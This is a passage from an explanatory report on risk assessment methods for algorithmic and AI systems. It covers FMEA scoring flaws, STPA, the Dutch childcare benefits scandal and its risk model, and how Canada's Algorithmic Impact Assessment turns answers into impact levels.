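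Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. They are promoting their own method, however, and the image generator study cannot show whether they are right, because nobody knows how many problems there were to find. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) came closer to measuring what FMEA misses. It compared the findings of two hospital teams, which had analysed the use of two antibiotics, with 22 incidents in the hospitals' records. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Experienced staff can overlook missed doses on their own wards, so developers will probably overlook more in a product that strangers use for their own purposes.

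### When a minor harm outranks a grave one

Suppose an image generator sometimes reproduces a stranger's medical photograph. A team gives this failure 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection. The generator also blurs the background of some pictures, which the team scores 3, 4 and 4. The risk priority numbers are 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 and 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, so a team that fixes the highest-numbered failure first would start with the blur.

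In the 2023 study, a shortage of training data similarly ranked as more urgent than a breach of privacy. The researchers gave a complete failure to filter out sensitive data the highest possible severity, 10, but thought it fairly unlikely (4) and easy to detect (2), for a product of 80. A filter that removed too much and left the dataset too small scored 8, 7 and 2, for a product of 112.

However, the scores only put failures in order and do not measure how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the team relabelled the two highest severity levels from 9 and 10 to 20 and 30. The order would be the same, so the scale would contain the same information. But the medical photograph would now score 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 and move ahead of the blur, so the ranking depends on the choice of labels and cannot be a reliable guide to which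 harm is worse.

Shebl and colleagues describe other odd effects of multiplication, taken from earlier engineering literature. The product can take only 120 of the whole-number values from 1 to 1,000. A severity of 3 with other scores of 8 and 8 gives 192, as does a severity of 8 with other scores of 3 and 8, but raising the severity by one point adds 64 in the first case and only 24 in the second. How much a disagreement over severity changes the result therefore depends on the other two scores.

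Adding the ranks would make sense if each step on every scale multiplied the underlying quantity by the same factor, because adding ranks would then be equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The medical photograph would score 13 and the blur 11, so with a factor of ten per step, the photograph would be 100 times as great a risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a car safety procedure that adds ranks on logarithmic scales in this way. However, the severity scale in FMEA runs from annoyance through the loss of secondary and primary functions to danger, which are different kinds of effect, so no single quantity increases from one level to the next.

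Quality Digest, a trade magazine, compares a failure that scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with one that scores 3, 8 and 10. Both products are 240, but the first failure can kill a customer, while the second can at most annoy one. The car industry's older practice worked around this problem by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. According to AIAG (2019), an American car industry body, its new handbook with the German association VDA replaced the risk priority number with tables of "action priority", which give most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection.

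Other fields still multiply the scores. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers checks in radiotherapy, acknowledges that the occurrence and detection scales are highly non-linear but keeps the usual formula for consistency and convenience.

Ranking failures by severity first would have moved the privacy failure to the top of the image generator's list. But this approach depends on the severity scores, and Rismani and colleagues took their scales from the car industry. They gave a severity of 6 to a filter that lets through prompts with inappropriate language, and 7 to a filter that rejects harmless prompts. That order may well be right for an artist with a deadline. Someone demeaned by a picture made from an inappropriate prompt would probably disagree, but that person is not the customer, and a rule that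 prioritizes scores of 9 and 10 would not help them because the filter's failure scored 6.

Detection also works differently for this kind of harm. A factory inspector can catch a faulty part before it reaches anyone, so better detection lowers the risk. Some of the generator's controls worked the same way, such as checking the data before training. For the prompt filters, however, the control was to monitor feedback from users, who complain only after something has gone wrong. Such monitoring can prevent the harm from recurring, but it does not protect the people in the first harmful picture.

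### What practitioners made of the methods

A year before the image generator study, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 people what they thought of FMEA and STPA. The interviewees dealt with the social and ethical risks of learning systems at six companies, mostly large multinationals. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. The answers are therefore first impressions from people who had not tried the methods. The paper also prints FMEA's detection scale the wrong way round, so that a failure would become more urgent the easier it was to notice.

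Most interviewees wanted structure, as their companies assessed risks in different and often improvised ways. They liked having a fixed order of steps that led from a failure to its causes and controls. They also liked that STPA starts from what people could lose and shows how a learning system relates to the people and other systems around it. One researcher valued that it revealed several points where a team could intervene.

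The obstacles were mostly organisational. Product teams earn recognition for launching products, and a risk assessment can delay a launch. In some companies the ethical review was optional. Interviewees could not always tell who was responsible for checking a dataset that several products shared. Those who found a problem often lacked the authority to have it fixed. A product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" to use the methods. STPA seemed more demanding than FMEA because it was less familiar and required more cooperation between teams.

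*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, reports that language models can speed up writing an FMEA. But the models' scores for severity, occurrence and detection are inconsistent, so people have to check them.

The technology caused other difficulties. An FMEA needs a list of functions, but a large model does not divide neatly into parts with one function each. Both methods need a context of use, which a general-purpose image or language model may not have. Interviewees also doubted that anyone could score the likelihood of a social harm. One said, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

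Rismani and colleagues also identify a limit that training would not remove. Either method might make a system that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but neither can settle whether anyone should automate that classification. Designing out the hazard could in this case mean not building the system, but a team that starts by listing the system's functions has already assumed that it will be built.

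### A severity scale that includes discrimination

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that assessors should evaluate the risks of each use of a general-purpose model separately rather than judge the model as a whole. To supply the missing context, they should first define the conditions under which the system is meant to work, including the application, the people involved and the groups it might treat unequally. Makers of self-driving cars already do this when they approve a car for motorways in clear weather but not for city streets.

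Khlaaf also thinks that FMEA is the wrong tool for such systems. A mechanical part fails at random, at a rate that engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of its design, whenever the same conditions arise. A filter that does not recognise a slang word will delete it every time. This is a good reason to distrust the occurrence scores in the image generator study. It is a weaker objection to the list of failure modes, because the researchers found the problem with new words without knowing how often it would occur.

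Her severity scale is adapted from an American military standard and from earlier work on models that write code. It includes harms that the car industry's scales were not made for. Here are its levels in shortened form.

| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, significant loss of assets, irreversible and significant environmental damage |
| 2. Critical | Discrimination, manipulation, incitement or radicalisation that may cause mental or physical harm; consequential errors that affect many people; considerable loss of assets |
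| 3. Major | Injury to a few people, or consequential errors that affect them; moderate loss of assets |
| 4. Minor | Injury or errors without long-term harm; negligible loss of assets |

Each hazard also receives a letter for its frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In one example, a program for recognising skin cancer was trained on data that underrepresents some groups of patients, and is more likely to miss the disease on darker skin. Khlaaf rates this 2B, meaning critical and probable. Keeping the number and the letter separate, instead of multiplying scores as the risk priority number does, shows whether a rating is high because the harm is severe or because it is frequent. The letter is still hard to choose, and Khlaaf regards estimating the likelihood of failures in AI systems as an open problem.

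The scale lists discrimination beside a considerable loss of assets, so an assessor has to consider it, and ranks it above an injury to a few people. But discrimination counts here only if it may lead to mental or physical harm. The scale has no level for a wrong without harm, such as secretly using ethnic origin to choose which benefit claims to investigate. A significant loss of assets is in the top row with death. The table does not specify whose assets, so a company could rate a large loss of its own above discrimination against its customers.

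The scale also makes severity depend on how many people a failure affects. A consequential error is major if it reaches a few people and critical if it reaches many. An assessor will therefore rate the invented benefits agency's 20,000 wrongful refusals critical if they are considered together, but major at most if each is considered alone. Considering them together is clearly better when they share a cause.

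### From failures to measurements

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) has since applied STPA to the most advanced AI models. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) also uses STPA, and has people who represent the public interest help map the system. It gives the wrongful denial of benefits as an example of a loss.

A control structure is of little use, however, if its feedback measures the wrong thing. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers and tried to connect each measure to a hazard and a harm. For a lending system, for example, the measure could be the share of each group that receives a loan. The hazard is that the shares are too unequal, and the harm is that people are denied loans they should have received.

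To recognise the hazard, an assessor needs to know how much inequality is too much, and only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion. One rule of thumb requires the selection rate of a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. If half of the most advantaged group's applications succeed, at least 40% of the disadvantaged group's should. The rule is easy to apply, but it is much harder to explain why 80% should be acceptable for loans, benefits and job interviews alike. Safety engineers face the same question when they decide which risks are tolerable, but they have records of deaths and injuries to work from.

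Most measures also concerned a single component. Of all the measures, 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, with some assessing both. Only a quarter covered how people interacted with the output. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users later experienced. A good fairness score for a model is therefore weak evidence that the people it affects are better off, and a mitigation that improves the score may not reduce any harm.

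The gaps were widest for harms to society as a whole. About a quarter of the measures were in this category, but they covered only how well people could understand a system and how much energy and other resources it used. The collection contained no measure of harm to culture, the wider economy or political life.

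## Dutch social security: harm produced across many organisations

A fairness score for one model would have shown only a small part of what went wrong in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax administration treated tens of thousands of parents as cheats and demanded repayment of benefits that many were entitled to. A learning system chose some of the families for checks, but politicians had also called for a crackdown on fraud, officials read the law in the harshest way, and judges upheld their decisions.

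### The fraud policy and the risk model

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of a nursery or childminder, and most of it if their income is low. The benefits office of the tax administration pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settles the difference afterwards. Parents have the money when the bill arrives, but any mistake in the estimates can leave them in debt.

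In 2013 Dutch television reported that gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register an address, claim rent and healthcare benefits, and go home. Politicians demanded tougher action, and the government expected the extra checks to pay for themselves. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025) write in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* that the focus on efficiency and fraud in the early 2010s was instrumental in starting the scandal. Politicians had been pushing benefit agencies towards this focus since the 1990s.

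Also in 2013, the benefits office began to use a risk classification model trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The model scored claims, and officials examined those with the highest scores by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), reported that for part of this time one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreign residents can also qualify for the benefit, and the AP judged this use unlawful and discriminatory. Separately from the model, the office had also used nationality to search for organised fraud and had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have deleted years earlier.

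A learning system can also reproduce the habits of the staff whose decisions it learns from. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes this problem in predictive policing. Officers make more arrests in districts they watch closely, and the records of those arrests become training data for the next model. In a benefits office, closer checks on foreign parents would similarly uncover more errors among them, even if they made no more errors than other parents.

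### From a flag to a full repayment demand

A high score sent the claim to an official, who could not see the reasons for the score and asked the parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. The score alone did not stop anyone's benefit.

The next step caused most of the harm. The office held that parents had to prove they had paid the full cost of the childcare, including their own contribution, and it set their entitlement for the whole year at zero if they could not. Suppose a year's childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered 80% of it, and the parents could prove payment of only €9,500. A proportionate correction would reduce their benefit from €8,000 to €7,600 (80% of €9,500), so they would owe €400. Under the office's reading of the law, they owed the full €8,000, 20 times as much.

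The office could also accuse parents of intent or gross negligence. Parents with this label could not get a payment plan suited to their income, and the office refused to cooperate in settling their debts.

Some families came under suspicion for reasons unrelated to the model. Special teams investigated childminding agencies they suspected of organising fraud, and could stop benefits for all of an agency's clients at once. In 2014 they did this to about 300 parents who used an agency in Eindhoven. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

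### How it came to light

The lawyer Eva González Pérez took up the cases of the Eindhoven parents, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised their treatment as disproportionate. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, advised her superiors that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. They did not follow her advice, which became public only in 2020. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing the government for answers.

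In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". It criticised the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, and found breaches of basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. The AP fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its handling of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud. One part of the state paid both fines to another, and together they total less than a thousandth of what the state now expects to spend on redress.

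### The harm and the compensation

Many families built up steep debts and had to sell their homes or cars, and Dobbe also mentions divorces and suicides. He puts the number of wrongly accused families at more than 26,000, but the count has risen since. Palmen (2026), now the state secretary in charge of the compensation, reports in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* that 69,577 people had applied for compensation by the end of 2025 and that the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. The scheme for victims' children covers 122,715 people.

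Some of those children went into care. According to 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a government letter, these families suffered an accumulation of state interventions that began with the wrongful repayment demands. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from a foster family. The government had promised to review the files of all such placements but is not doing so for now. Without that review, it is hard to tell how many placements the debts caused.

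An assessor at the benefits office would probably have judged the severity of a mistaken demand by the sum involved. The worst consequences came later, when a creditor, a landlord or a child protection agency took action affecting a family already in trouble. Each organisation dealt with one part of the problem, and none was responsible for assessing the combined harm.

For material damage, the compensation scheme awards 25% of the amount a parent lost. For non-material damage, it awards €500 for each half-year that the problems lasted. The minimum payment is €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The €500 rate does not vary with severity, so a parent who lost sleep and a parent who lost a home receive the same amount for non-material damage over the same period. Parents can claim further compensation for their actual damage, which requires a judgement about each case.

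This part of the scheme is badly behind. About 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision on their actual damage, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), the Council of State's summary of two rulings of 2 December 2026. The court has suspended penalty payments for late decisions on these claims until June 2027 because the penalties were not speeding up the office's work. Four out of five parents choose to have a foundation that listens to their story handle their claim, rather than use the ministry's online service. The foundation completes about 300 claims a month and needs to reach at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The government wants to finish by the end of 2027 but will probably miss that target. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde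 Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) puts the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million. The budget for the whole operation is €11.3 billion.

The bill may grow further. In a ruling published in November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for damage suffered by one victim's children, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

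### What the model caused

The model selected parents for checks. It used foreign nationality as a sign of risk, which made foreign parents more likely to be checked and wronged them even if the check went in their favour. But the repayment rule did not come from the model, and the model cannot have selected anyone before 2013, while the compensation scheme covers cases from 2005 onwards.

The ministry's own test for whether the office was biased against a parent concerns the conduct of officials. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists five things that assessors look for:

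- the office stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case;
- it asked the parent for too wide a range of documents;
- it carried out a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- it did not ask for further information when something was missing;
- it refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

A clerk with a paper file could have done any of these. Replacing the model with a random draw would have spread the checks more evenly across Dutch and foreign parents, but a lost invoice would still have led to a ruinous demand for repayment. The parents in the example above would have owed €400 if the office had corrected mistakes in proportion, but the discrimination would have continued if it had kept the model.

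Discrimination also extended beyond the model. By the end of 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 individual complaints of racial discrimination against the benefits office. It found indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, in 27 cases and direct discrimination in one. These cases cover only people who chose to complain, so they are weak evidence of how common discrimination was among all the victims.

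Dobbe gives the technology a larger role, writing that AI systems "played a central role in causing these harms". That is fair for the selection of some families but not for the size of the debts. His account also moves straight from SyRI, a different fraud detection system that a Dutch court ruled unlawful in 2020, to the childcare case, so readers could easily mistake the two for the same software. He does add that the system was part of a wider structure of policy and governance, which he and his colleagues later tried to analyse.

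### Two benefit agencies under analysis

The 2025 study examines two agencies that use algorithms to award benefits and enforce the rules. UWV handles unemployment and disability benefits, and SVB pays state pensions and child benefit. The study does not cover childcare benefit. Segeren did the research as an intern at the AP, which the government had made the country's algorithm watchdog in response to such scandals.

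Segeren and colleagues combined actor analysis with STPA, using documents and interviews with experts. Actor analysis maps who is involved in a problem, what they want, how they see it and what power they have. The researchers used its results to set up the STPA, which looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. An STPA usually covers one organisation or a few, but these agencies exchange data with each other and with municipalities through a network called SUWInet, so the analysis had to extend beyond any single agency.

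The actor analysis found that the agencies face conflicting demands, which the study calls "double binds". They need algorithms to do their work, but also have to control the harm algorithms can do. Politicians and the public want them to standardise and automate, but also to treat people humanely. They have to both serve and police citizens, and should find solutions that suit each person while treating everyone equally. The analysis also found that some of those most committed to preventing harm had little power. Interest groups had to rely on informal influence, and the new watchdog had no formal powers over algorithms at the time.

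The study identified six losses:

1. A citizen receives benefits unjustly, deliberately or by accident.
2. A citizen does not use benefits they are entitled to.
3. An agency assesses a benefit incorrectly.
4. A citizen undergoes unjust or disproportionate investigations or measures.
5. A citizen does not receive help efficiently.
6. A citizen cannot exercise their rights.

It then connected three hazards to these losses.

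| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| Algorithms use flawed logic | Incorrect assessment (3), unjust investigation (4), inefficient help (5) |
| Algorithms use flawed information | Undeserved benefits (1), incorrect assessment (3), unjust investigation (4) |
| Citizens misunderstand the role of algorithms in the benefits system | Undeserved benefits (1), unused benefits (2), inability to exercise rights (6) |

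These hazards are very general and only partly fit the childcare scandal. The use of nationality was flawed logic. But a program that set a year's benefit to zero over a missing receipt would have used accurate information about the receipt and followed the law as the highest court then interpreted it. The hazards cover that rule, which did the most damage, only if an analyst counts the law itself as flawed logic.

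Such a rule fits more easily among the unsafe control actions, meaning decisions or omissions that can lead to a hazard. Segeren and colleagues sorted these into three groups. The first covers the processes in which agencies use algorithms, such as calculating a benefit, starting an investigation or informing a citizen. The second covers the agencies' other work, including developing and monitoring models, consulting citizens and instructing staff. The third covers actions outside the agencies, including automatic data transfers between government bodies and the making of laws and policy. A harsh repayment law can therefore count as an unsafe control action by parliament, which an audit of the software would not reveal.

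The study ends with three loss scenarios, one for each hazard. In the scenario about flawed information, the cause can be the exchange of data between agencies. Suppose one agency records income in the month a person earns it, and another in the month the employer pays it. When software at the second agency compares the records, it finds a discrepancy and flags the claimant for possibly concealing earnings. Neither agency's own checks would catch the problem, because each record is correct by that agency's definition. A change in one database can also trigger automatic changes in others. Segeren and colleagues suggest common definitions, better communication between the agencies, and a map of how their systems and policies depend on one another.

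In the scenario about misunderstanding, people do not know whether an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, so they cannot properly contest it or trace a mistake to its source. Supervisors often knew little more, because the law did not require agencies to register their algorithms.

### From a demand for efficiency to an unjustified investigation

The scenario about flawed logic extends from national politics to a single claimant. Segeren and colleagues describe the factors in general terms, so the details in the scenario are invented.

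1. Politicians call for lower costs and less fraud, and the ministry turns this into targets for the agency.
2. The agency's board passes the targets on to managers, who judge the selection software by two figures, the number of cases closed and the money recovered.
3. Developers look for patterns that raise those figures. They flag people whose income changes more than three times a year, because past files with that pattern often contained errors.
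4. Nobody asks a citizens' panel about the rule. Its members might have pointed out that seasonal workers have such incomes for innocent reasons.
5. The money recovered goes up, so the managers see no problem. Neither of their figures counts the people who had done nothing wrong.
6. A caseworker notices how many of the flagged people pick fruit for a living, but has little time for each file, does not know how the software selects people and may not drop a case.
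7. A fruit picker who reported every change correctly receives a demand for a year's worth of documents.

This chain can harm the fruit picker even if nobody in it breaks a rule or intends harm. The agency could intervene at several points by collecting a wider range of signals than its performance figures, involving citizens in the design, or giving caseworkers more discretion. Segeren and colleagues add that discretion works only if staff have the knowledge, ability and freedom to use it, which depends on training and on instructions from above.

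The scenario shows how such a harm could come about. The study does not estimate how often it happens at UWV or SVB.

### When preventing one loss causes another

The list of losses includes both undeserved payments and unjust investigations, and an agency that reduces one may increase the other. Suppose 2,000 of an agency's 100,000 claims involve an undeserved payment. If the agency investigates the 5,000 claims with the highest risk scores, it finds 1,000 undeserved payments and investigates 4,000 honest claimants. If it investigates 10,000, it finds 300 more undeserved payments and investigates another 4,700 honest claimants. The study does not assess whether finding those 300 is worth the additional investigations, because STPA treats every loss as something to prevent and provides no weights for comparing them.

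People also disagree about whether a given case is a loss. An official who asks an honest claimant for one invoice has arguably done nothing unjust, and opinions on this may change with the political mood. According to Segeren and colleagues, the scandal had shifted Dutch opinion from efficiency and fraud towards care and service by the early 2020s. Efficiency has recently regained support because of new AI tools and a shortage of staff.

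The compensation scheme has the same difficulty. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, whose sources said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and that this had delayed help for the real victims. The ministry rejects the figure. One point in dispute is whether the office wrote to parents before stopping their benefit. The office has records of sending standard letters, but the ministry argues that these do not show whether or how the parents responded, and that only reassessing every case could settle the matter. The ministry has ruled this out to spare parents further uncertainty.

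Palmen's figures are consistent with either view. A quick initial check did not identify about 14,740 of the recognised victims, roughly a third. The state recognised them only after a fuller assessment in which parents could tell their story. The quick check may have missed thousands of genuine victims, or the fuller assessment may have been too generous. The state chose to risk paying people who were not victims rather than risk turning away people who were. It had made the opposite choice in the fraud campaign.

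Segeren and colleagues did not turn each hazard into constraints, which are specific requirements that the system must always meet. This step is normally part of STPA, and it might have helped more than any other with these conflicts. The researchers explain that they wanted to understand losses and hazards, and that constraints were difficult to specify for a system of this kind and breadth. Managers at UWV can therefore use the study to see where harm could arise, but it gives them no testable requirements.

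Constraints seem quite possible for a single benefit. Most of the ministry's five signs of bias become constraints when reversed. An office must assess the individual case before it stops a benefit, request only documents that bear on the claim, ask again when something is missing, and keep any correction in proportion to the error. An inspector could check a sample of files against each constraint. The constraints would also ease the conflict between the two losses. Offices could carry out as many investigations as before and still recover money from people who were not entitled to it, but an investigation would do far less damage to an honest family. However, meeting the constraints would take more staff time, and slower service is itself on the list of losses. The ministry also compiled its list after the harm had happened, and it would have been much harder to write such constraints in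 2013.

### Dobbe's case for system safety

Dobbe had argued in 2022 that system safety, the engineering discipline STPA comes from, is the right approach to such harms. He contends that no improvement to a model can make its use safe, because harm arises from how the software, people and institutions interact. A more accurate risk model, for example, would not have changed the repayment rule.

Dobbe applies four conditions to the childcare case. A controller should have a goal that includes safety constraints, the ability to affect what it controls, a way to observe the results, and a model of the process it is trying to control. In his reading, the childcare system could affect families because it informed decisions about them, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, contained no safeguards and did not represent what a mistake would do to a household. He argues that a process model covering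 the family's finances and health would have led to constraints against unjustified accusations and to proper ways of contesting them.

This explains much of what happened, but missing information was not the only problem. Palmen's superiors received her advice in 2017, which was the kind of feedback a safe system needs, and did not act on it. Dobbe covers this under safety culture, which requires that staff can report problems without fear to people who can act on them. He also cites safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's finding that systems drift towards higher risk, especially when pressure to save money dominates. If that is right, the renewed Dutch interest in efficiency is a warning that agencies can act on before anyone is harmed.

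Dobbe prefers setting constraints to aiming for a low probability of failure. A rule that nobody loses a benefit without an individual assessment protects every claimant, including the few whom a low failure rate would still harm. He is also wary of blame, because an organisation looking for culprits may stop looking for causes. Parents whom the state has wronged may reasonably want it to look for both, and Dobbe maintains that system safety has helped organisations define individual responsibility more clearly.

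The main difficulty is that system safety developed in fields such as aviation, where everyone agrees that a crash is a loss. If the benefits office had carried out an STPA in 2013, its managers would probably have ranked undeserved payments as the worst loss, and might have left out disproportionate repayment demands because the courts were approving them. The method would then have helped the office to control fraud more tightly. Dobbe recognises this danger and writes that these methods "will always redraw, solidify, and impose power relationships". He wants analysts to state whose view of safety they have adopted and to give more influence to the people who need protection.

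Actor analysis partly addresses this, because it records who has a stake in the system and how little power some of them have. But the 2025 study identified losses from documents and expert interviews, and had no procedure for deciding between a minister's fear of fraud and a parent's fear of the tax office. In a democracy, that decision belongs to parliament and the courts, which sided with the minister for most of the scandal.

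## Canada's impact questionnaire: severity turned into a score

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire to decide how much scrutiny an automated decision needs. Departments complete it for each new system, and the score determines which safeguards apply, including whether a person must make the final decision.

### Who answers the questions, and when

The rules in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* cover any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. This includes programs that follow fixed rules as well as learning systems. The directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Secretariat's background page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Systems still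 in testing are exempt, as are bodies that answer to Parliament, such as the offices of the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

The directive also applies when software only contributes to a decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of an administrative decision. The directive would therefore probably have covered the Dutch risk model, which chose families for checks and left the rest to officials.

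A senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for completing the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which dates from May 2026. The department first completes the assessment at the start of the design phase, when the answers can still influence the system. It does so again before launch, to check that the answers match what it built, and publishes this second result in English and French on the government's open data portal. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

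The questionnaire has 65 risk questions in six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% | Reasons for automating, effects on disabled people |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% | What the system can do and who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% | Whether it keeps learning and can explain its outputs |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% | The kind of decision |
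| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% | Rights, health, economic interests, reversibility |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% | Personal information, security classification, bias |

The impact questions also cover equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, the environment, and how well the system works for people with different backgrounds. Asking about duration and reversibility is particularly useful for benefit decisions. A family may be able to borrow from relatives if its money arrives a week late, but if the delay lasts two years it may lose its home and not get it back when the money is finally paid.

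### From points to a level

The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score, *R*, which has a maximum of 169. Another 41 questions, about consultation and protective measures, produce a mitigation score, *M*, with a maximum of 77. The current score, *S*, then follows a simple rule:

- if *M* is below 80% of its maximum, *S* = *R*;
- if *M* is 80% or more of its maximum, *S* = 0.85 × *R*.

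The department expresses *S* as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

Suppose a system that assesses disability benefits has a raw score of 98 points, or 58%, which puts it at Level III. The department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the reduction, because the threshold is 80% of 77, or 61.6. With 62 or more, the score falls to 83.3 points, or 49.3%, and the system moves to Level II. With 61 or fewer, the score stays at 58% and the system remains at Level III.

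The reduction lowers a system's level only if its raw score is slightly above a boundary. It moves systems with raw scores between 51% and about 58% from Level III to Level II, and those between 76% and about 88% from Level IV to Level III. A system with a raw score of 65% stays at Level III however many mitigation points it has.

### What each level requires

These are some of the requirements in the 2023 text of the directive.

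| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Software may take it | Software may take it | A human must take it | A human must take it |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
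| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department can also meet the requirement for outside review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes, and tell clients how they can challenge a decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened transparency, the accountability of senior officials, testing and monitoring. How much humans are involved still depends on the level.

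Under the 2023 table, the disability benefits system's fall from 58% to 49.3% means that software may refuse a claim by itself and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system. A department that documents enough other precautions can avoid the requirement for a human decision, even if none of those precautions would catch a wrongful refusal.

### Points for declared measures

The mitigation questions mostly ask whether something exists or has been done, such as audit trails, an appeals process, data quality checks, a privacy assessment, and consultation with people inside and outside government. The department should be ready to provide documents as evidence on request. But the scoring rule does not account for how much harm these measures prevent, so an appeals process that corrects most wrongful refusals can earn the same points as one that claimants never use.

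The measures also don't have to address the risks that produced the raw score. The reduction applies to the whole score, so encryption and removing names from data can help lower a score that is high because refusals endanger people's health. Consultation is worth at most 10 points and the other measures 67, so a department could consult nobody and still reach the 62 it needs. An engineer who follows ISO/IEC's order of preference would check whether a design change could remove each hazard, and would not let a good guard on one machine offset a missing guard on another.

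The questionnaire can also understate risk when a department does not know an answer, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. On risk questions, however, a team that has never investigated whether its system works equally well for different groups can receive a lower score than one that investigated and found a problem.

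An older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* lets departments use it as many times as they need during a project. A team can therefore compare designs before committing to one, but it can also find out which answers would bring the system's score below a threshold. Readers of the final published result cannot tell how the team used it.

### What a total can hide

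Adding points avoids the odd effects of multiplying scores in FMEA, but a total can still hide a severe harm. A system with the maximum score for impact and for the kind of decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 of 169 points (36%) and be at Level II. A system with no impact points and the maximum in every other area would have 117 points (69%) and be at Level III. Real systems would be less extreme, since a system that can ruin people's lives will probably score points in other areas too. But the first system would need about 26 more points before a human had to make the final decision.

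The data questions have the greatest weight, slightly more than the impact questions. A file's security classification has little to do with how much a claimant suffers from losing an income, although secret or badly managed data can cause harm.

The directive also describes the levels in words, and these descriptions can conflict with the scores. Level IV decisions "will often lead to impacts that are irreversible and perpetual", but a decision with irreversible effects can still score under 50%, because reversibility is only one of many factors that add points. The car industry has an older rule of always attending to the most severe failures. A similar rule here could place any system with a "very high" answer about health, rights or livelihood at Level III or above, whatever its other answers.

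### A published assessment

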